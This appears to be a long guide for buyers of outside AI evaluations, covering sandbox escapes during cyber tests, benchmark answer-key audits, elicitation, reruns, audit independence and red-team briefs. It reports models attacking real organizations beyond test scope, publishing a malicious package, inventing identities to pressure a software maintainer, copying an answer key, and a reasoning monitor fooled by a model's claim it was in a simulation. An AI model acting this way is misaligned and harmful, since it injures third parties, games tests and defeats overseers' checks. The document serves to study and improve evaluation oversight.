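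Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack and, after a background check, also wrongly believed that no real company used the name. A little-known website was using it. Irregular's instructions included the simulated target's addresses, but according to Anthropic, none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were in scope. A model that failed to reach the simulated company could therefore find a real one with the same name and continue the attack there.

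In most runs this did not happen. In six of the runs that Anthropic first reviewed, Claude attacked real systems belonging to three organizations, mostly with basic techniques. Four of those runs hit the same target, where the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed before the registry removed it.

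Anthropic says that neither company validated every route to the internet before the tests or monitored the logs during them, and that both could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterward. Irregular adds that it usually had 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations. The runs that went wrong at Anthropic lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so the schedule left little time for a careful check first. A buyer that sets such a short deadline is partly responsible for the checks the vendor skips.

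The earliest of these incidents dates from April, but nobody noticed any of them until late July. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. (Frenkel's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* links that breach to Irregular, but Robinson points out that it began in OpenAI's own environment.) OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, and on July 27 it told Irregular and the affected organizations. The two organizations it was able to reach had not detected anything.

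Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also been involved. Their instructions, too, said there was no internet access, and one model exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had gained internet access through the evaluator's misconfiguration and exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. Meta promised a full account, but much less is known about its case.

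Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find what had gone unnoticed for more than three months. It had the transcripts and people able to search them, but nobody had been told to look or given the job. The overworked contracting officers in Warren's study had a similar problem, and hiring more experts without assigning them the check would not have solved it. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, was more forgiving and thought the field probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt has the better case regarding the open internet connection.

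Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, selected with the help of an AI agent, in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious.

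Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in ways that favored carrying on. One model had stopped when it realized its target was real, which Anthropic first reported as encouraging, but the same model kept attacking in most of the reruns. A buyer should not count on the model to notice a mistake in the setup.

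METR's investigation agreement lasts eight weeks, with the option to extend, and gives it access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of models hacking third parties.

### Why sampling transcripts would have failed

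Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. Sampling had almost no chance of catching the incidents, though it is a prudent way to check for many other faults.

Six of the 141,006 runs contained an intrusion. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random, without error, would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶). A 50% chance would require reading about 15,400 transcripts, and a 95% chance about 55,000. At ten minutes each, which is optimistic for runs this long, reading 15,400 would take about 2,600 hours, more than a year of one person's work. Reading all 141,006 would still have missed the January incident, because it was not among them. The reviewers had drawn up the list based on which tests they believed could reach the internet,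 and those beliefs needed checking.

The open connection was presumably there in every run of an affected test, whether or not the model used it. An engineer could have found it on the first attempt by loading an outside web page from the test machine.

Checking the configuration beforehand is the better way to catch faults that are the same in every run, especially if they rarely have a visible effect. Examples are an open connection that should be closed, the wrong model snapshot, a safeguard left on by mistake, a task with no solution, and a fictional company that shares its name with a real one. Sampling transcripts is better for faults that occur in only some runs and are fairly common. If a tool crashes in 5% of runs, a random sample of 60 transcripts has a 95% chance of including a crash.

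A configuration check can also miss flaws that nobody knows about. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's environment had no direct internet access and would have passed a simple connection test, but the models got out through an unknown software flaw. To guard against this, a buyer needs people who try to break the environment before the test and a monitor that can stop a run in progress.

### What Anthropic now requires of outside testers

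Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards must commit to these rules. Because a commitment is easy to give, a buyer needs a way to verify each one. The table pairs Anthropic's requirements with practical checks and the kind of person who could carry out each check.

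| Requirement | How a buyer can verify it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed environment that connects only to the model's API, with access keys kept outside | Try to reach outside addresses from within, by every available route, before each evaluation | Network or infrastructure engineer |
| An attempt by the model to escape, under close human supervision, before testing begins | Read the transcript and judge whether the attempt was a serious one | Security engineer who has broken out of such environments |
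| Proof that the task has a solution | Run a known solution in the exact environment the model will use | Someone able to solve the task unaided |
| A prompt that sets out targets, permitted actions and network limits | Read the final prompt, compare it with the actual network rules and look up every fictional name | Evaluation engineer with experience of security testing |
| A live monitor that ends a run when the model leaves its scope | Stage a harmless violation and time how long the run takes to stop | Monitoring engineer, plus someone on call with authority to halt the test |

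Testers must prove that a task is solvable because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another way, as happened in several of the incidents. Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, an instruction still applies, but a claim would be false and would give the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the test.

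The monitor has to follow network activity as well as the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the incidents through its new tools, the live blocking monitors caught them reliably. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the malicious package incident because it accepted the model's description of the run as a simulation. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the replays are weaker evidence of how well the tools would catch new ones.

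The requirements leave room for judgment about internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need it, because real attackers use the internet and an offline test may understate what a model could do. Anthropic will consider such cases individually, depending on whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. To decide, the lab needs someone who understands both what the test would lose without a connection and how well the monitor works. According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off access altogether until it has a new way to contain the models.

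The rules also apply only to cyber tests that partners run with their own software. A vendor that tests models for biological or financial risks may be just as wrong about what its environment can reach.

### When several labs share one vendor

Irregular had about 45 employees, by Frenkel's count, and tested models for three of the largest labs, so one mistake affected all three. Sharing a vendor can also be an advantage, because any one client's careful check can protect the others. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic.

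But each client may then leave the checking to someone else. Suppose three labs each have a 50% chance of testing the vendor's network connection. The chance that none of them does is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If each lab relaxes because its rivals use the same vendor, and its chance of checking falls to 20%, the chance that nobody checks rises to 0.8³, or about 51%. That is slightly worse than if the vendor had a single client with a 50% chance of checking.

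Confidentiality can also delay a warning. Irregular timed its public account to follow its customers' statements, and it now wants rules for sharing evidence such as transcripts to be set before an incident. A buyer could require a clause letting the vendor immediately tell its other clients about a fault in a shared environment, without naming the lab that found it.

A faulty setup can also make the test results unreliable. A model that spends hours on a real website is not doing the exercise, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would have done. If three labs use the same faulty exercise, anyone comparing their models will be relying on three sets of doubtful scores, and any agreement among the scores will look like confirmation.

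### An expert tester that left the connection open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the technical staff to design and run its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, 2026, describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

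This time the network was configured correctly. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. An engineer checking the setup against the specification would have found the connection open, as intended. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

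The specification had other gaps. OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems outside it, but did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This mistake does not fully explain the misbehavior, because in other runs the model misbehaved even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

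AISI's staff did shorten the incident. The activity began on July 25, and on July 28 the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, the team had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. At Irregular, comparable activity went unnoticed for months. AISI was partly lucky to catch it, since Tor traffic is conspicuous and the alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had nothing in place to monitor the evaluation itself.

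Sampling transcripts would have worked much better here than at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unsanctioned behavior in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, so a random sample of ten transcripts would have had about a 93% chance of including at least one of those nine. Reviewing the sample would still have come too late for the people the model was already contacting.

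AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Internet access is no longer the default, and staff have to justify it. That rule will work best if the justification is reviewed by someone other than the person who wants a realistic test, and reviewed again for each new model.

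## Checking evaluation results before relying on them

A vendor can run a test in a sealed environment, on the right model, with someone watching, and still deliver a wrong score. The answer key may contain errors, the model may have found a way to pass without doing the task, or the tester may have given the model too little time. The buyer should check the answer key first, because rerunning the test with a wrong key will give the same wrong score.

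### Auditing the tasks and answer keys

OpenAI abandoned the coding test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, although its problems had been carefully checked before its release in 2024. Each problem is a real bug report from an open-source project. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. For the pre-release check, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had taken six months to rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting it.

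OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. Of the 138 problems, 82 (59.4%) turned out to be faulty. Most of these had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests looked for a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other problems had tests for things the description didn't ask for. One described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

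The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 found difficult. Nobody audited the other 362. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If a model working only from the descriptions could pass none of the 82, its best possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading models were already within three points of that.

Some models were also using information that was not in the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the release notes of the software it was fixing, including a detail that the tests required but the description omitted. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs that they had seen the problems in training. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems.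 Faulty tests therefore lowered the scores while memorized answers raised them, and readers could not tell from the final percentage how much each contributed.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement after checking it for memorized answers but before auditing its tasks in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the later audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, though only about 70% were sound, so at least a tenth of the tasks must have been broken but passed by a model.

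The agents did well, but they were weaker at identifying faults that inflate a score. Engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. A buyer can reasonably use agents for a first pass, as long as engineers who could do the tasks themselves review a share of the results.

A software engineer can't check a chemistry answer, however. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and in 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent specialists to compare each official answer with published research. The research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20%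 depended on interpretation. The Decoder reported the first figure more exactly in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

If 29% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 71%, and a real ten-point gap between two models will appear as about seven points. The problem is more serious if a lab has decided to add safeguards once a model scores 75% on such a test. A perfect model would never reach that threshold, and a model that did would probably have memorized some of the wrong answers. The error rate is disputed. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's makers, ran its own check and found a rate of 18%, which would still leave a perfect model with a score of only 82%.

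The way the makers chose questions helps to explain the errors. They wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and according to The Decoder, experts spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to verify the answer fully. Keeping only the questions that models miss raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The makers would keep the 190 sound questions that the models miss. They would also keep all 50 with wrong keys, because a correct answer to those would be marked wrong. The error rate would rise from 5% among the submissions to 21% in the finished test.

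To save time, an auditor should start with the tasks that strong models keep failing, as OpenAI did, because bad answer keys are concentrated there. The auditor should then check some passed tasks for tests that are too easy to satisfy. The buyer can hire specialists by the hour for this work, but its own staff have to choose the questions, brief the specialists and settle disagreements between them. Sometimes another organization has already done the work. FutureHouse, for example, has released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

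### Reading transcripts of failures and successes

Once the key is sound, an engineer should read the transcripts to see how the model reached its results. A crashed tool, a refusal or an exhausted budget can look like a lack of ability. Successes need as much attention as failures, because the model may have cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

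In an attempt at one of AISI's cyber benchmarks, for example, Kimi K3 downloaded the answer key from GitHub. A scoring program that checked only final answers would have given the model credit. Frontier Security's researchers read what the model had done, but took longer to describe the cause correctly. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* recounts a dispute over whether the model or the test environment was to blame. Frontier first stressed that the model had reached the outside internet, and on August 8 clarified the part its own network settings had played. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, still held that the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped it.

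*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) points out that the model never solved the challenge on its own. The transcript is therefore very little evidence of whether Kimi K3 can hack, but it does show that the model will look for an answer key and use it if it can. A buyer could use that finding to decide how closely to supervise the model, but would have to run the test again to decide whether it is dangerous in an attacker's hands.

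A setup error can also leave a result meaningful but narrower than it looks. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had switched off the safeguards, and there were no active defenders. It also disclosed that a setup mistake had given the models more initial access than it intended. The runs therefore show what the models can do from that starting position, but not whether they could have reached it themselves. The result is still alarming, since the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. But before comparing it with the result for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, a buyer would have to ask whether that model had started with the same access. Transcripts can show whether the models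 used the extra access, but finding out whether they needed it would take a few runs without it.

Errors in a set of runs can also cancel out. Suppose a vendor reports that a model solved 15 of 50 tasks, or 30%. The buyer's engineer reads all 50 transcripts and finds that a tool crashed in five of the failures and that the model copied the answer in two of the successes. Without those seven runs, the score is 13 out of 43, which still rounds to 30%. A plausible score is therefore not evidence that the test ran properly, and the five crashed tasks still need to be rerun.

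Someone who knows the harness and the subject can read fifty transcripts in a few days. For thousands, staff can use software released by AISI, including Inspect Scout and Transect, to search and follow long runs. Automated searches miss things, so staff should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the software passed over. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an agent's search overlooked one of the four intrusions during Irregular's tests.

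### Judging how hard the tester tried

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester did too little to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance, through better prompts, better tools or more time. When the ability is dangerous, weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Time is often the main constraint. Standard evaluations cap how much computing power a model can use on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changed how capable models seemed, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. AISI and Irregular concluded that testers need to give recent models very long runs to measure their cybersecurity capabilities.

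A buyer should ask for scores at several budgets. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks when the tester spends $10 on each, 20% at $100 and 30% at $1,000. The score is still climbing, so an attacker with more money would probably do better than 30%. If the three scores were 28%, 30% and 30%, the buyer could be much more confident that the model was near its limit with those tools.

Success rates also depend on how attempts are counted. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's average success rate on one set of cyber scenarios as 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a set of smaller challenges, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 "at least once". An at-least-once rate can be much higher than the average. For example, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The at-least-once rate is the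 right one for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the average is better for an attacker whom a single failure would expose.

Elicitation is hard to judge from a written report, so the buyer needs an engineer who has made models perform well on similar tasks and knows how much a good harness can add. The most direct check is to give that engineer a handful of tasks the model failed in the vendor's evaluation and a few days to solve them with the same model. If a better prompt or one more tool solves several of them, the vendor gave up too early. This check works less well if the model underperforms on purpose (*sandbagging*), because a model that recognized the vendor's test may also recognize the engineer's.

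### Rerunning a sample

*Re-performance* means repeating part of a vendor's work independently to see whether the result holds. Suppose the vendor again reports 15 of 50 tasks solved, and the buyer's engineer reruns 20 of the tasks and gets 10 solved. The vendor's rate is 30% and the buyer's is 50%, so the vendor seems to have missed a good deal. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would divide it by its standard error:

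z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares solved and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. This gives a z of 0.20 / 0.129, or about 1.5. By convention, a difference counts as real when z is about 2 or more. If the two sides were measuring the same ability, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly 12% of the time. The buyer therefore can't conclude from the rerun that the vendor was wrong, or treat it as confirmation of the vendor's result.

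With 100 tasks on each side and the same two rates, z would be about 2.9, and chance would produce such a gap only about 0.3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 50%, each side needs about 90 tasks. Rerunning 20 tasks can catch a vendor that invented its results but will miss many serious mistakes.

The formula treats the two sets of tasks as unrelated, although the engineer reran some of the vendor's own. It is usually better to compare the results task by task with McNemar's test, which ignores tasks on which both sides got the same result. Suppose both run the same 100 tasks, and the vendor solves 30 and the buyer 40. Treated as separate samples, these results again give a z of about 1.5. But suppose the buyer solved 12 tasks that the vendor missed, and missed two that the vendor solved. If differences in either direction were equally likely,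 a split at least this uneven among the 14 tasks would occur only 1.3% of the time. The engineer also learns which 14 pairs of transcripts to read.

The engineer has to choose the tasks at random. If all 20 had come from the vendor's 35 failures, solving 10 would mean something different, because the vendor had solved none of them. Each task also needs several runs, since two runs of a model that solves a task half the time will differ half the time.

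Even a real difference may not be the vendor's mistake. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the nonprofit Epoch AI, explains that Epoch AI's own scores on the benchmark use only the 484 problems it could validate on its systems, and that it upgraded its harness considerably in February 2026. Differences between its scores and a lab's, or between its newer and older scores, may therefore come from the software. The engineer should first rerun the sample with the vendor's harness and settings to check the vendor's records, and then with a different harness to check whether the result depends on the vendor's.

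Many analysts could do the statistics. Access is a bigger obstacle, because a rerun needs the same snapshot of the model, which a lab has and a regulator may not. The computing cost can be modest. AISI put its median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network at $168, so twenty such runs would cost about $3,400, plus the engineer's time.

### Asking whether the conclusion follows

A tester's conclusions may not follow from its results, even when the results are accurate. Irregular grouped a set of challenges by difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, perhaps because the groups are small or because what is hard for people may not be hard for models. Until the buyer knows why, it should be wary of any safety argument that depends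 on the difficulty labels, such as a claim that a model can handle only the easier attacks.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a more consequential gap. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Because most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

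METR observed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest answer anyone could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have ticked that box whether they each thought the chance was 1% or 49%, so the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low, even if everyone answered honestly.

METR found other weaknesses too. Anthropic followed up with the five of the 16 employees who had first given a higher answer, which could have pushed the answers in one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR also objected to the reasoning, because AI could dramatically speed up research without replacing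 every researcher, while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's months in public use without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but the survey was inadequate evidence for it. A lab that doesn't notice this may make a good decision this time and then rely on the same survey for a more dangerous model. Spotting the flaw required some knowledge of survey design and the habit of asking what the results would have looked like if the claim were false, but no coding.

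The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR worked out that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but if the estimate were only 2% too low, the true figure would be above two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

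Jurkovic and colleagues were more critical of the August report's section on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider without those examples could have checked every step of the public argument and still been too reassured.

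### Challenging errors without controlling the verdict

Outside assessors also make mistakes, and a lab needs a way to correct them. But it is hard to keep the lab's right to correct facts from becoming a right to approve the findings.

METR's handling of the February report is a good example to follow. Anthropic shared non-public material on March 6. METR sent itemized disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions of its review on April 27. In the first, METR judged Anthropic's report as it stood. In the second, it allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and dropped only two objections, about the miscounted employee and a missing "modest". METR published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so anyone can see what the lab agreed to fix and what it did not. It advised readers to rely on the original (METR (2026)). In March, it had also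 published two versions of an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR (2026)).

Anthropic could still have vetoed or redacted the February review, but it did neither. Even an unused veto may influence a writer who knows about it, and readers can't tell whether it did. METR said at the time that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR has since obtained this for its six-person embedded team.

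A contract can separate a lab's requests by type and settle in advance who decides each one:

| What the lab wants | Who decides | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| To correct a number, date or description | The assessor, after looking at the lab's evidence | The corrected text and an entry in a log of changes |
| To remove confidential material | The lab, within categories agreed beforehand | A notice of the removal, and whether any finding depended on it |
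| To delay publication while it fixes a weakness | The lab, up to a fixed limit | The original date and the reason for the delay |
| To soften a conclusion | The assessor | The conclusion unchanged, with the lab's reply beside it |

The log should record every request, the evidence for it and the assessor's decision. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had made minor changes to wording and method after hearing from Anthropic, and that none affected their conclusions. This disclosure is helpful, but readers have to take it on trust, whereas they could check it against a log. If some entries are confidential, the assessor can at least publish how many requests of each type it received and accepted.

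A short statement about redactions takes almost no effort to write. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, states near the top that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The lab needs someone technical to prepare its side of this, because a lawyer can contest the tone of a finding but can't show that a test used the wrong model snapshot.

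### What an independent evaluator needs

An assessor with full control of its report's text can still have little to say if the lab sets a narrow scope. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. A report written on those terms could be accurate and still miss the most important cause of the breach.

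Brundage and colleagues propose the fullest set of minimum conditions. Evaluators would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between labs and evaluators would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient assessor. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one stopped being true. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have to meet these conditions and would gain from more demand for audits.

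Brundage and colleagues also sort audits into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading labs. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now, so anyone who relies on an audit today is assuming that the lab told the auditor the truth.

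How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see. When the auditors measured whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's inner workings. But that inner access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for another. The models being audited were small classifiers in both experiments, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a frontier model. Still, if a lab refuses an evaluator one kind of access, the evaluator can sometimes ask for more of another, but it needs to know when that won't work.

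Some critics doubt that any such terms would make METR independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. It also quotes METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to decline the audit. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because even the embedded team works at Anthropic's invitation. The published reviews are some evidence of independence, since METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic could still have stopped publication. But in all three reviews of the February and August risk reports, METR also agreed that the risk was low, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it agreed because of the evidence or the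 relationship.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence behind evaluators' verdicts should be public. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so these verdicts are partly a matter of opinion, and nobody can build safety standards on opinions they can't inspect. Making evaluators more independent would not solve this problem. Publishing the evidence would also help buyers with few experts of their own, because other specialists could then find errors for them, such as a faulty answer key or a badly worded survey.

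## Directing outside red teams and acting on their findings

A buyer can audit an evaluation's tasks and answer key because the vendor has written them down. But red teamers decide much of what to try as they go, so the buyer may learn little from their report about what they never looked for. The buyer therefore has to specify as much as it can in the brief. After the red team reports, the buyer's staff have to fix each problem it found.

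### Writing the brief

A brief starts with a *threat model*, which states who might cause what harm, to whom and how. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team does this. It recommends choosing the harm first and working backward to the ways someone could bring it about, because this ties the tests to real risks. The harm depends on the product as well as the model. A model used to summarize patients' medical records can do damage that it couldn't do as a creative-writing assistant.

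A threat model can include ordinary users as well as attackers. Microsoft's team also plays users who run into a failure by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to get one. Outsiders hired for their skill at breaking safeguards may not test for accidental failures unless the brief includes them.

The buyer then needs a coverage table listing the combinations of harm, language, tools and user that the team should test. Six harms, ten languages, four sets of tools and three kinds of user make 720 combinations, and a team with 200 hours would have less than 17 minutes for each. Someone who knows the product has to choose which ones to test. At OpenAI, internal teams usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know what the model should be able to do, according to Ahmad,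 Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Outside experts then refine or widen these priorities.

If the vendor writes the brief instead, it could test all six harms only in English, without tools, while playing an attacker. It could then truthfully report that it had covered every harm after testing six of the 720 combinations. This could happen without dishonesty, because the vendor may not know which languages the buyer's customers speak or which tools will launch next month, and easy failures make a report look productive. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that took more effort could go completely untested.

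The table below shows a hypothetical red-team brief for an assistant that reads email, searches the web, speaks aloud, and has many users in the Philippines.

| Harm | User to imitate | Languages and tools | What the vendor's own brief might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | Scammer | English and Tagalog; voice and email | Typed English only |
| Leak of private data | Outsider with no account | English; email and web search | Nothing, if the vendor tests the model without tools |
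| Harmful reply to someone in distress | Ordinary user in a long conversation | English and Tagalog; voice | Short exchanges in English |
| Dangerous medical advice | Worried parent | English and Tagalog; web search | English questions, with no doctor to judge the answers |
| Unfair advice about job applicants | Recruiter with no bad intent | English; email | Nothing, if the vendor tests only for attackers |

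Earlier results can help the buyer decide where to spend the red team's hours. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with less training data. A buyer might therefore spend less time on Dutch and more on a language with less training data, such as Tagalog.

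Which version of the model the red team needs depends on the question it is investigating. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early version without safeguards can reveal a danger while there is still time to change the training, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Tests of the released product cover every safeguard, but the public is already using it by then.

Anthropic gave government testers broad access when the American and British institutes attacked its misuse classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes received prototypes of new safeguards, versions of the model with no, partial and full protection, and live scores from the classifiers. They also got documents on how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak, which saved them from "searching blindly",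 and were in daily contact with Anthropic at critical stages. Anthropic has an interest in promoting the partnership, but its account suggests how much staff time a good red team can take up. The unprotected versions also need the same sandbox checks as a cyber evaluation.

Guidance this detailed can steer testers toward problems the developer already suspects. Feffer and colleagues found that vague instructions avoid this bias but may produce findings with little relevance to real use. A buyer could assign most of the hours to the coverage table and let the team decide how to use the rest.

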